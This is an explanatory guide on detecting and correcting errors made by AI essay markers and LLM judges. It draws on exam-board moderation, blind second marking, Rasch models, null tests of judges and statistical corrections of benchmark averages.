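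When the two marks are far apart, a third person can decide the final mark, preferably without knowing which one came from the AI. Averaging the two may sometimes work as well. Meadows and Billington cite a study of undergraduate psychology in which the marks that pairs of examiners agreed on were almost identical to the averages of their separate marks. In the English scripts Vidal Rodeiro studied, though, the principal examiner's decision usually differed from the average.

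If the second checker is another AI, it should also mark blind. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges scored work from 0 to 5 after seeing an invented earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. The judges also saw an attempt number, so the invented score may not account for the whole effect.

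The operator also needs to test the checkers. Answers with agreed marks can test their blind marking, as seeds test examiners. To test how checkers respond once they see the AI's mark, the software can occasionally show a false one. Some false marks should be too high and others too low, by both small and large amounts, and all of them should look like real AI marks. In an American study from the 1980s, some markers admitted treating test scripts differently because they could tell the scripts were photocopies. The software must also remove every planted mark before anyone uses the results.

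False alarms matter as much as missed errors. Suppose 2% of an AI's marks are wrong and a checker performs like the experts in EduPanel. Out of 1,000 marks, the checker will flag about 9 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Most flags will therefore be mistaken, and someone has to review them before anyone changes a mark. The operator also needs to plant a fair number of errors, because with 50, a catch rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

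### What blind checking costs

Marking blind takes no longer than marking with the first marker's annotations visible, at least when checkers read the work properly. Examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's study marked five or six scripts an hour either way, although some had expected the annotated ones to go faster. The extra work comes from settling the additional disagreements that blind marking produces.

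In that study, the principal examiner reviewed every script on which the two marks differed by more than 10% of the marks available. In English, 45% of the blind marks and 11.5% of the sighted ones needed a review. For a sample of 150 English scripts, the first marking would take about 27 hours. At the principal examiner's speed of five scripts an hour, settling the disagreements would add about 13 hours after blind marking and three and a half after sighted marking. Blind checking would take about a third longer in total. In Classical Greek, only 4% of the blind marks needed a review, which would add little more than an hour.

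An operator who only wants to measure the AI's average error can avoid most of this work, because the calculation uses the blind marks and nobody has to settle individual disagreements. Sighted checking takes even less time if checkers skim, as some of Cuff's moderators did when a script matched their expectations, but those are the scripts where a shared mistake would go unnoticed.

A sighted check is enough when the AI's mark is unlikely to sway the checker's judgement, such as when checking that a total is correct or that the AI has marked every page. It also suits an investigation into a known fault, since the investigator needs to compare the AI's marks and reasons to find out what went wrong. If an AI evaluator has approved dangerous medical advice, the person who reviews it should see everything at once. Blind marks are necessary when the result will be published as an accuracy figure,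 used to train the AI, or used to decide whether it can stay in service.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

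The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, so it covers an AI that marks students' essays but not one that grades another model's answers in a laboratory test. The duty was due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. It does not bind English exam boards for qualifications they offer only in England.

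Article 14 does not say whether a reviewer should mark before or after seeing the AI's score. Knowing that the AI can be wrong seems to be weak protection on its own, since the experts in EduPanel knew this and still missed more than half of the planted errors. A record of reviewers' blind marks and of how many planted errors they caught would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate from a course on automation bias.

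## Telling systematic error from ordinary disagreement

Blind checking gives the operator a list of differences, each the marker's mark minus the reference mark. Most are ordinary disagreement. An analyst looks for patterns among them, such as a marker who always marks low, or who marks low only for certain candidates.

### Five patterns in the differences

The table gives invented differences for four markers who each marked the same eight essays, out of 15, in the order listed. Pupils who speak English as a second language wrote essays 2, 3, 7 and 8.

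| Essay | Reference mark | Severity | Central tendency | Drift | Bias towards a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 (second language) | 4 | −3 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 (second language) | 9 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 14 | −2 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 6 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 (second language) | 11 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 8 (second language) | 13 | −1 | −2 | +2 | −3 |
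| Average | 9 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Severity is a constant tendency to mark too low, and leniency is the opposite. Either one shows up in a marker's average error. Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, so weak essays gain marks and strong ones lose them. Drift is a change in severity over time. The drifting marker in the table starts two marks too harsh and ends two marks too generous, so the errors cancel out and can't be seen in the average, which is zero.

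The last marker takes an average of two marks off the second-language pupils' essays and none off the others. The overall average of −1 would make this marker look slightly severe towards everybody. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting differential rater severity in a high-stakes EFL classroom writing assessment*, calls this kind of bias differential rater functioning, meaning that the marker's habits change with something irrelevant to the work, such as the candidate's gender or race.

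The fifth pattern, halo, can appear only when a marker gives separate marks for separate qualities. A strong impression of one quality affects the marks for the others, as when a marker judges style correctly but lets it influence every other mark.

| | Style | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant essay | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Clumsy essay | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Eight essays are far too few to establish any of this. If ordinary disagreement has a standard deviation of two marks, the gap between the averages of two groups of four essays has a standard deviation of 1.4 marks, so a two-mark gap could easily be chance. With 50 essays in each group, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.4 marks, and a two-mark gap is hard to attribute to chance. Searching through many groupings also produces false patterns. An analyst who tries 20 unrelated groupings, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has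 about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so surprising patterns are worth confirming on fresh essays.

A noisy reference mark can make a perfect marker appear to have central tendency. Suppose the marks that essays deserve have a standard deviation of 3, and the reference is one person's mark, with an error of standard deviation 2. The highest reference marks are then partly due to luck. When the reference is four marks above average, a perfect marker's mark will be about 1.2 marks below it on average, and when the reference is four marks below average, about 1.2 marks above it. The gap shrinks to 0.4 marks if the reference is the average of four independent markers.

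### The many-facet Rasch model

Boards can also look for severe markers without any reference marks, by comparing markers with one another. Simple averages are a poor guide if one marker happened to receive weaker candidates or harder questions. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the effects of candidate, question and marker together:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − S − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a candidate gets k marks on a question, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of one mark fewer. B is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the question and S the severity of the marker. Fₖ allows for some marks being harder to earn than others. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits.

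Suppose a candidate has an even chance of getting 4 marks rather than 3 from a marker with a severity of zero. With a marker of severity 0.4 logits, the odds fall from 1 to e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and the chance of the higher mark falls from 50% to 40%. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and severities that best fit all the marks. An analyst can also estimate a separate severity for each question, week or group of candidates, although the model is then strictly no longer a Rasch model.

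The model estimates only how severe markers are relative to one another. If every marker is equally harsh, harder questions would explain the marks just as well.

### Spotting unusual markers while marking continues

A board gains most from such an analysis if it gets the results before marking ends. In *Quality control of marking* (Cambridge Assessment, 2006), Bell, Bramley and colleagues considered on-screen marking in which software splits scripts by question, sends the answers to markers at random and collects the marks as they arrive. Because the answers are allocated at random, all the markers of a question should have similar averages, and one whose average is much lower than the others' is probably severe.

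They compared the Rasch model with a simpler "means model", which splits the marks into parts due to candidates, questions and markers. It was meant only to tell senior examiners whose marking to look at first. They had several reasons for wanting something simpler:

- Fitting a Rasch model takes many rounds of calculation, which a board would have to repeat on fast-growing data.
- It would be difficult and expensive to build into a system that has to work under pressure every summer.
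- There was little evidence that its assumptions held for papers mixing many types of question.
- It is hard to explain to people without technical training.
- The point at which the software stops calculating can affect which markers it flags.

The simulations used a GCSE Leisure and Tourism paper with 16 questions worth four to nine marks each. In the first test, 16 markers had severities ranging from −0.40 to +0.40 logits. The Rasch model ranked them all correctly, while the means model made a few small mistakes among markers near zero, where they matter least. In the second test, 12 markers were each too harsh or too generous by 0.5 logits on a single question, and both models clearly identified the right marker every time.

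Erratic markers, whose errors are large but have no consistent direction, were harder to find. Bell and colleagues compared how widely each marker's marks varied. On the shorter, more tightly specified questions, the erratic marker's marks always varied most, though sometimes only slightly. The longer answers showed no clear pattern, presumably because the candidates' own marks vary so much on them.

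The means model's results are encouraging because the simulation should have favoured the Rasch model, whose formula is closely related to the one that generated the marks. They show that the means model can detect a marker who is harsh on one question. But the simulation included only faults that someone put into it, so the means model might still miss a kind of error nobody had thought of.

### How much markers drift

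*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, measured drift in the 2008 national English writing tests for 14-year-olds. It compared the marks that markers gave in the checks they had to pass during the marking period with an expert panel's marks. At the first check, senior markers were on average 0.8 marks too generous on the longer writing task. On the shorter task, experienced markers were 0.4 marks too harsh and new markers 0.9.

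Most of the later changes were too small to distinguish from chance. On the shorter task, though, experienced markers had become about a quarter of a mark more generous by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. This moved both groups closer to the panel, so drift can be an improvement. The markers knew they were being checked and could lose the work if they did badly, so their ordinary marking may have drifted differently.

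Small average changes can also hide larger individual ones. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that the accuracy of new markers, experienced markers and team leaders changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly. A board that tracked only the average could miss a marker who was becoming harsher while a colleague became more generous.

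### What a single AI marker takes away

When one AI marks everything, there are no other markers to compare it with. Question difficulty (D) and marker severity (S) then appear in the Rasch formula only as a sum. If the AI gives low marks on question 7, the question may be hard or the AI may be harsh on it, and we can't tell which from the AI's marks alone. Low marks for second-language pupils could likewise reflect weaker answers or harsher marking.

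A panel also reduces the effect of each member's quirks, as in the earlier simulation, where different people marked the two English essays. But an AI that marks down unusual arguments does so throughout every candidate's paper.

A single marker is fairer than a team of markers in one respect. If an AI is two marks too harsh on every script, the candidates keep their order, and the board can lower the grade boundaries by two marks. With human examiners, some candidates get a harsh marker and others a generous one, and moving the boundaries can't correct that. The danger with an AI is that it may mark some kinds of answer more harshly than others.

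Williamson quotes a 2013 description of the move from human to machine essay scoring as trading random error for systematic error. That might be a good trade, because an operator can find and fix a systematic error. The public may still dislike it. Newton, whom Williamson also cites, observes that parents and students tolerate random error more readily than bias, because random error doesn't systematically favor anyone. A language model may also produce both kinds of error, since its marks can vary between runs.

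### Human–AI differences are not like human–human differences

An AI that disagrees with human markers no more than they disagree with each other is not necessarily as good as a human marker. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), the guidance of the American testing organisation ETS, explains why. If answers go to human markers at random, the differences between two markers come from their individual habits, and can be related to the candidates' characteristics only by chance. The differences between an AI and a human marker also reflect the human's habits, but they may include a systematic difference that always affects the same kind of candidate.

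For example, suppose each human marker's errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks, so the difference between two markers has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. An AI gives second-language pupils, who wrote a fifth of the essays, four marks too few, and gives everyone else one mark too many. Its average error is zero and its error variance is also 4, so its differences from a human marker also have a variance of 8. On these two figures, the AI looks like another human marker. But the human errors are spread over all the pupils, while the AI's large deductions all fall on second-language pupils.

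Common measures of agreement can also be misleading about the size of an AI's errors. Casabianca and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, study a measure that first subtracts the human noise, estimated from double-marked answers as described earlier:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared AI–human difference − human error variance) ÷ variance of true marks

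An answer's "true" mark is the average it would get from a very large number of human markers. In the example, if the true marks have a variance of 16, the PRMSE is 1 − (8 − 4)/16, or 0.75. Under the ETS guidance, a PRMSE below 0.70 is very limited evidence for using an AI's scores, and one above 0.95 means they are largely interchangeable with human scores. Casabianca and colleagues mention one question where a standard measure of agreement was 0.86, normally good enough for live use, but the PRMSE was only 0.25.

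The PRMSE measures only how much error there is. It would be 0.75 whether the AI's errors were spread randomly across pupils or all affected one group.

### Repeated runs and small edits

The operator of a single AI marker can still separate its random error from its systematic error by running it several times on the same essay. If an essay with a reference mark of 9 gets 12, 11, 13, 12 and 12, the AI consistently marks it too high. If it gets 6, 12, 8, 11 and 8, the AI is right on average but unreliable. Boards can't easily do this with human examiners, who would remember the essay.

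Repeated runs cannot show why the AI is generous. To find out, the operator can edit the essay, as in the earlier test for a confident tone, by changing something that should not matter, such as the font, the pupil's name or the spelling of a place. The operator needs to run each version several times, or ordinary variation may look like an effect of the edit. If an edit consistently lowers the mark, that is strong evidence of a fault, and nobody has to decide what the essay deserved. This only works if the operator thinks of the right edit.

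### Null tests of AI judges

The extreme case of a meaningless edit is no edit. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two identical answers to AI judges whose task is to choose the better one. The right verdict is a tie, and a preference for either copy is a response to nothing, like the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark.

These were real runs of AI models. In the main study, two models judged 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for systems that score AI answers, under two sets of instructions. Neither model ever preferred one of two identical copies over the other. Finding no such preference in 102 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

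Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge is useful, since a judge that always declares a tie would pass. Usami and colleagues therefore also gave the judges one good and one bad answer to each question. With neutral instructions, the model Qwen2.5-32B chose the benchmark's preferred answer 82% of the time. With stricter instructions, this fell to 59%, too low to meet the study's standard. The stricter instructions reduced wrong choices from 35 to 16 in 204 comparisons, but raised ties from 1 to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie.

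In a repeat with other models, gpt-oss-120b chose the preferred answer 89% of the time under neutral instructions, but it also preferred one of two identical copies in 2 of 102 comparisons. Although that rate is low, two cases were too many for the study to rule out a true rate above 5%. The two tests therefore detect different faults, and an operator needs both.

The average failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs, so the tests are "stratified", meaning that results are reported separately for each kind of input. The small model Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but preferred one copy on all 80 pairs of blank ones. Combining these gives a failure rate of 67%, even though every failure involved blank answers. When the two answers were different but equally good, the model picked the same slot before and after they were swapped in 58 of 60 pairs,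 so it nearly always chose by position.

An average can also hide a weakness. On a further 485 questions, one model passed both tests overall under the strict instructions, choosing the preferred answer about 80% of the time. But on questions about following precise instructions, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). The study treats the benchmark's labels as correct, so some of these apparent failures could be labelling errors.

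An operator whose AI gives marks instead of choosing between answers can adapt the idea by entering the same essay twice, under different candidate numbers and far apart in the queue. Two answers that look different but deserve the same mark make a harder test. Usami and colleagues built such pairs from short computer programs and used software to check that both versions gave the same result on every permitted input. No such check exists for essays. All three models they tested declared a tie on all 96 pairs of programs.

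### Comparing groups at the same reference mark

An AI may give second-language pupils lower marks because their essays are weaker or because it is biased against them. According to McCaffrey and colleagues, a common check is to compare the AI's average mark with the human average for each group. Testers usually investigate a gap larger than 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations of the human marks. If that standard deviation is three marks, the limit is 0.3 or 0.45 marks.

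Another approach is to compare pupils from different groups whose essays have the same reference mark, and check whether the AI marks them alike. This is closer to what most people mean by fairness, but noise in the reference can distort the comparison. Suppose one group deserves an average of 11 and another an average of 9, with the same spread and single-marker noise as in the central tendency example. Among essays with a reference mark of 10, those from the stronger group deserve about 10.3 on average and those from the weaker group about 9.7, so a perfect AI would appear to favour the stronger group by 0.6 marks. With four markers per essay, this false gap falls to 0.2. The ETS guidance suggests comparing pupils with equal true marks for this reason, though the methods are still new.

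Neither comparison can reveal a bias that the human markers share. If people also mark second-language pupils too harshly, an AI trained on their marks will learn to do the same, so its marks for those pupils will not look harsh beside the human ones. Editing the essays is a better test here, since correcting a pupil's articles and prepositions should not change the mark for historical argument.

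### A second, unrelated model

A second AI evaluator provides some of the comparison that a panel does. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a person can check those answers first. But two models may share biases from similar training text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines how far a panel of AI judges can replace human checkers. It proves that if three judges do better than chance and make their errors independently, their pattern of agreement is enough to work out how often the work is really acceptable, without any human labels. But independence is a demanding condition, and in the paper's simulations the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more alike. When people checked a random 10% of the work instead, the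 average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

### Error rates that do not transfer

The same paper discusses a common shortcut in testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Testers have people label a sample once, work out how often the AI judge is wrong, and use those error rates to correct every agent's score. This is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on every agent's work.

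Suppose the judge passed 90% of the true successes and failed 90% of the true failures in the labelled sample. The usual correction is then

corrected success rate = (judge's pass rate − 0.1) ÷ 0.8.

Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks but takes long routes, and the judge passes only 70% of its successes, along with 10% of its failures. The judge therefore passes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of A's attempts, which the correction turns into 45%. Agent B succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge is as accurate on its work as in the sample, so its corrected rate is the true 50%, and B wrongly ranks above A.

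Ameur and colleagues prove a general formula for the size of this bias. Their evidence on how much it matters comes mainly from simulations, and they say tests with real agents and live judges are still needed. In a simulation of four agents, the correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Checking a random sample of each agent's own work kept the average bias below 0.3 points.

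They also quote an earlier analysis of real judges, which they did not rerun. It used AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled records of AI agents using websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long records probably differ from short ones in other ways.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably correct its errors. If the judge is right 30% of the time on a certain kind of record and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs will be right only 22% of the time.

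A judge's error rates can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the judge. A new agent, or a model whose answers have changed during training, needs its own random sample of human checks.

### Re-testing after an update

Changes to the AI marker are easier to track. Usami and colleagues treat the model, its instructions and the software around it as one unit, and if any part changes, they count the result as a new judge. After an update, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 essays and compare the marks. The comparison needs no human marking at first, so noise in the reference marks cannot obscure the result.

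If an update to the AI evaluator changes the marks of 300 essays by two or more, people can read a random sample of those essays and decide which mark is better, without knowing which version gave which mark. They should also check a few essays whose marks did not change, because the update may have left an old fault in place.

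## Adjusting or re-marking after an error is found

By the time a check reveals a consistent error, the marker may have given thousands of marks, and people will have checked only a few of them. The operator of an AI marker can use either of the exam boards' remedies, adjusting the marks or re-marking the work, and a repaired AI can re-mark everything cheaply.

### OCR's adjustment, step by step

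Gill describes how OCR corrects a centre's coursework marks. If the moderator and the centre differ by more than the tolerance on any sampled piece, software fits a straight line to the pairs of marks, making the average squared gap between the line and the moderator's marks as small as possible. In Gill's 40-mark example, described earlier, the line is

moderator mark = 0.84 × centre mark + 3.62.

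A centre mark of 36 becomes 33.9, which rounds to 34, and a mark of 6 becomes 8.7, which rounds to 9. In the bottom tenth of the scale, the line bends so that zero stays zero. The table shows seven of the 15 pieces.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's mark | 36 | 36 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Moderator's mark | 34 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Final mark | 34 | 34 | 28 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

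Across the 15 pieces, the teachers and the moderator both gave an average of 23 marks, so adding or subtracting the same amount from every mark would not have helped. The teachers had spread their marks too widely, and adjusting them with the line reduces that spread.

OCR then compares the proposed changes with the two-mark tolerance. If none exceeds it, the centre's marks stand. Here, two pieces would gain three marks each, so OCR adjusts all the centre's marks, and the pupils on 36 lose two marks. The moderator gave 8 to each of the two pieces that gain marks, which was within tolerance of the centre's marks, but they end up with 10 and 9 because the line follows the trend across the sample.

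### Why every pupil's mark changes

If the board gave the moderator's marks only to the sampled pupils, two pupils with the same mark from the same teacher could get different results because the moderator read only one pupil's essay. AQA's *Moderation of Centre Assessed Work* calls this unfair, so AQA applies the line to every pupil.

This can look strange to an individual pupil. In AQA's example, a teacher gives a candidate 49, the moderator gives 46, and the final mark is 52. Pearson's *Coursework Moderation of Internal Components and Mark Adjustments* (2022) acknowledges that some pupils also get a final mark lower than both the teacher's and the moderator's. When the moderator has read every pupil's work, Cambridge OCR uses the moderator's marks, because there is no unread work whose marks need to be predicted.

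### The six checks, and the figures for 2012

OCR applies the line automatically if the case passes all six checks. If it fails any of them, a member of staff looks at it. Some centres failed more than one check.

| A person reviews the adjustment if | Centres, June 2012 |
|---|---|
| the line and the moderator differ on any piece by more than 10% of the maximum mark | 108 |
| the average squared gap between the line and the moderator's marks is above 3.5 | 980 |
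| the centre and the moderator differ greatly on a piece at either end of the sample | 403 |
| only one piece is outside tolerance | 482 |
| the average change, ignoring plus and minus signs, is above 15% of the maximum mark | 676 |
| the correlation between the centre's and the moderator's marks is below 0.75 | 139 |

The third and fourth checks keep any single piece from having too much influence, since one odd mark at the end of the range can tilt the line. Staff can leave a piece out and refit the line, or set the changes by hand.

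In June 2012 the checks flagged 2,102 centres, and staff changed the adjustment for 306 of them (about 15%). Gill takes this low rate as a sign that the formula works well. But staff saw the proposed adjustment before judging it, which probably made them more likely to accept it, as with sighted marking.

Of the 35,011 centres it moderated that summer, OCR sent 28.0% to regression (the line-fitting step) and adjusted 22.5%. Marks for the 188,091 candidates in the adjusted centres fell by an average of 3.9. About 83% of these candidates lost marks, 6% gained and the rest stayed the same. The adjustment rate varied widely between units. OCR adjusted 69 of the 90 centres taking one unit and none of the 191 taking another. If three-quarters of centres need adjusting on the same unit, the mark scheme may be as much at fault as the teachers.

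OCR does not seem to have published newer counts. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives official statistics, but only for reviews that schools request after results. Reforms since 2012 have removed coursework from many GCSEs, so the old percentages may no longer hold.

A mistake at the Welsh board WJEC gives some idea of how much these adjustments affect grades. According to Ofqual, WJEC failed to adjust teachers' marks for coursework that made up half of a GCSE. As a result, 847 students got grades that were too low and 680 got grades that were too high, together about 8% of the results. In October 2024 WJEC raised the low grades but let students keep the high ones, because they might already have used them.

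### What the straight line assumes

A straight-line adjustment assumes that the teachers put the candidates in the right order and that their error depends only on the mark. Suppose two candidates both have a mark of 30, but one deserves 26 and the other 34. Any straight line will give them the same adjusted mark. When a moderator seriously disagrees with a centre's rank order, AQA has the moderator mark more work, possibly all of it, or asks the centre to review its marking and then takes a new sample.

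A French oral examination in which the moderators worked without the teachers' marks provides better evidence for the first assumption than OCR's sighted marks. In *Differences in marks awarded as a result of moderation*, Good (1988) found that the teachers were generally more lenient than the moderators but ranked the candidates similarly.

Good also objected to boards' use of ordinary regression, which treats the teachers' marks as exact. Because those marks contain random error, as the moderator's do, the fitted line is too flat. Suppose the teachers and the moderator have the same standard and the same spread of marks, but both are erratic enough that their marks correlate at only 0.75. The regression line then has a slope of 0.75, so a pupil whom the teachers placed 12 marks above average ends up only 9 above, even though the teachers were no more generous than the moderator.

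A structural regression line allows for random error in both sets of marks. If the teachers and the moderator are equally erratic, the line's slope in this example is 1, and the pupil stays 12 marks above average. In *A method of moderation of school-based assessments*, Good (1988) concluded that boards should use a structural line and that the adjusted mark is generally preferable to either the teacher's or the moderator's.

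The ordinary line, which is flatter, does better predict what the moderator would have awarded, because a very high mark from an erratic teacher is probably partly luck. But under that line, a strong pupil loses marks because their teachers were inconsistent. Good's proposal is fairer to that pupil, although the board then needs to know how erratic each marker is. With consistent markers, the choice hardly matters. In Gill's example, where the correlation is 0.99, a structural line would have a slope of about 0.85 instead of 0.84.

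### Adjusting against examination scores

Some countries adjust coursework marks without relying on a moderator's marks. In statistical moderation, the board shifts and stretches each school's coursework marks to match the same pupils' examination marks:

adjusted mark = exam average + (exam spread ÷ coursework spread) × (coursework mark − coursework average)

Suppose a school's coursework marks average 30 out of 40 with a spread (standard deviation) of 5, and its exam marks average 22 out of 40 with a spread of 4. A coursework mark of 35 is 5 above the average, so it becomes 22 + (4/5) × 5, or 26.

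Murchan, Shaw and Likhovtseva (2025) compared 13 examination systems in *Policy and practice in relation to external moderation of school-based assessment*. New South Wales, Victoria and Ghana use statistical moderation, and South Africa combines it with re-marking a sample. Hong Kong uses statistical moderation for large subjects in which the coursework and the exam test much the same things, and relies mainly on moderators' judgement for other subjects.

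Statistical moderation is cheap and avoids the risk that the teacher's mark will influence a moderator. But if a school teaches practical work well and exam technique badly, its pupils lose the benefit of the practical work. A pupil's coursework mark also depends on how classmates do in the exam. If they do badly enough to lower the exam average by one mark, everyone's coursework mark falls by about one too.

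An operator could align an AI marker's marks with exam results in the same way. This would correct their average and spread but leave the ranking of pupils unchanged, so a pupil who lost marks for quoting the passage would still be at a disadvantage.

### What boards do with an errant examiner

Boards have more options with their own examiners. WJEC (CBAC in Welsh) stops an on-screen examiner who gets too many seeds wrong. According to its *Marking of examination scripts*, the examiner then discusses the problem with a senior colleague and must mark further items before returning to live marking. The board may permanently exclude the examiner from one question and let them carry on with the others.

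When scripts are marked on paper, a senior examiner reviews 25 from the first third of an examiner's marking. The board later decides whether to keep the examiner's marks, adjust them over all or part of the mark range, or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again.

Adjustment is suitable when an examiner is consistently harsh or generous, because the marks still rank the scripts correctly. No formula can recover the right marks from an erratic examiner's marking, so someone has to re-mark the scripts.

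Retraining examiners during marking can make their marks harder to adjust. If an examiner who has been three marks too harsh gets feedback halfway through, the later scripts may need a different correction from the earlier ones, or none. Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009), in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, describe this as a traditional reason for leaving examiners alone once they have passed their first checks. Some examiners also overcompensate for harshness and become lenient.

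Sykes and colleagues tested whether repeated feedback was worthwhile. At Cambridge Assessment, 33 experienced examiners marked the same 100 answers to a GCSE English question worth 30 marks, in five batches of 20. Two of the four groups learned how far their marks were from the reference marks, while the other two learned only where they had departed from their own usual standard. Within each pair, one group got feedback once, after the second batch, and the other got it after the second, third and fourth batches.

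| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the reference mark | 2.55 | 2.43 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

The largest improvement came straight after the first round of feedback, and the type of feedback made no further difference. However, every group received that first round, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. The groups that got no more feedback also kept improving in the fourth batch. There is firmer evidence that two extra rounds of feedback had no measurable effect.

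An AI marker has no comparable learning curve, but changing its instructions partway through marking makes adjustment difficult in the same way. Unless the operator re-marks all the work with the new version, the marks from each version need their own correction.

### Correcting an average with many AI scores and few human ones

If the AI's scores are used only to calculate an average, such as a model's result on a benchmark, the operator can correct the average without finding out which scores were wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to do this.

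Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and an AI judge passes or fails each answer. People mark a random 400, accepting 240 (60%) and rejecting 160. The judge passes 228 of the accepted answers (95%) and 48 of the rejected ones (30%), or 69% of the 400. It passes 71% of the 9,600 unchecked answers.

The simplest correction, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the nine-point gap from 71% and gives 62%. It works like the correction to an AI's average mark described earlier. A tuned version, called PPI++, uses the AI's scores only as much as they deserve:

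estimate = human rate + λ × (AI rate on unchecked answers − AI rate on checked answers)

The estimate uses only the human verdicts when λ is 0 and equals the simple correction when λ is 1. The best value depends mainly on how well the AI's verdicts predict the human ones. Here it is about 0.7, so the estimate is 60% + 0.7 × 2 points, or 61.4%.

The other approach, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes, is the general form of the error-rate correction described earlier for AI agents:

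estimate = (AI pass rate − pass rate on bad answers) ÷ (pass rate on good answers − pass rate on bad answers)

This is (0.71 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 63.1%. The table gives approximate 95% margins, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formulas.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human marks alone | 60.0% | 4.8 |
| Simple correction | 62.0% | 3.8 |
| Tuned correction | 61.4% | 3.5 |
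| Correction from error rates | 63.1% | 5.3 |

The tuned correction is as precise as about 730 human marks without the AI. The correction from error rates is less precise than using the human marks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the error-rate correction always has a larger variance than the simple correction in large samples, and they find the same in simulations.

The correction formula can also fail badly when a judge is weak or when people have marked few answers of one kind. If a judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of ten. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an audit of AI systems that recommend products missing from the catalogue. For one film catalogue, people had labelled only three recommendations as missing, and three of the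 four corrected rates came out below zero.

All of these estimates need a random sample of answers checked by people. Most such methods also assume that the operator fixed the sampling plan in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. If earlier results influenced which answers people checked, the operator needs a method designed for that.

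### Correcting one person's result

Correcting the average does not correct any individual verdict. If the error rates in the example hold for all 10,000 answers, the judge wrongly passed about 1,200 and wrongly failed about 300. The correction removes the net error of 900, or nine percentage points, but nobody knows which 1,500 verdicts were wrong. That uncertainty is acceptable for a benchmark, but not if the answers belong to students who will each pass or fail.

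A judge that is poor on single cases can still be useful for estimating averages. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers. With enough human labels, verdicts like these can help to estimate how often each chatbot wins.

To correct a student's mark, the operator has to apply a rule to every similar mark or have someone mark that student's work. The rule is sound only under the conditions that apply to teachers, and AI markers often break them. If an AI takes two marks off the 3% of essays that quote without quotation marks, a fitted line would add an average of only 0.06 marks per essay, and the affected pupils would still be nearly two marks short. (A line does no better with marks that a few candidates have inflated on purpose.)

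### Recalibrate, re-mark a category or withdraw everything

The operator can recalibrate (adjust all the marks by a formula) if blind human marks put the work in nearly the same order as the AI and the error changes smoothly with the mark. The error should also look the same for each question and each group of candidates. The operator should fit the formula on one set of human marks and test it on another, because a formula can fit 15 essays well by chance.

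The human marks have to be reliable too. If OCR finds that a moderator's work is unsatisfactory, it has the coursework from that moderator's centres moderated again. An operator who discovers that a checker misread the mark scheme should likewise redo every correction that relied on that checker's marks.

If the error affects only one identifiable kind of answer, the operator should have all answers of that kind re-marked. At three minutes each, 300 answers would take a person 15 hours. A repaired AI could re-mark them in minutes, with people checking a sample of the new marks. The repaired AI is also worth running on the other answers, because any whose marks change substantially may be of the affected kind. People should check some of these other answers too before the operator lets their marks stand.

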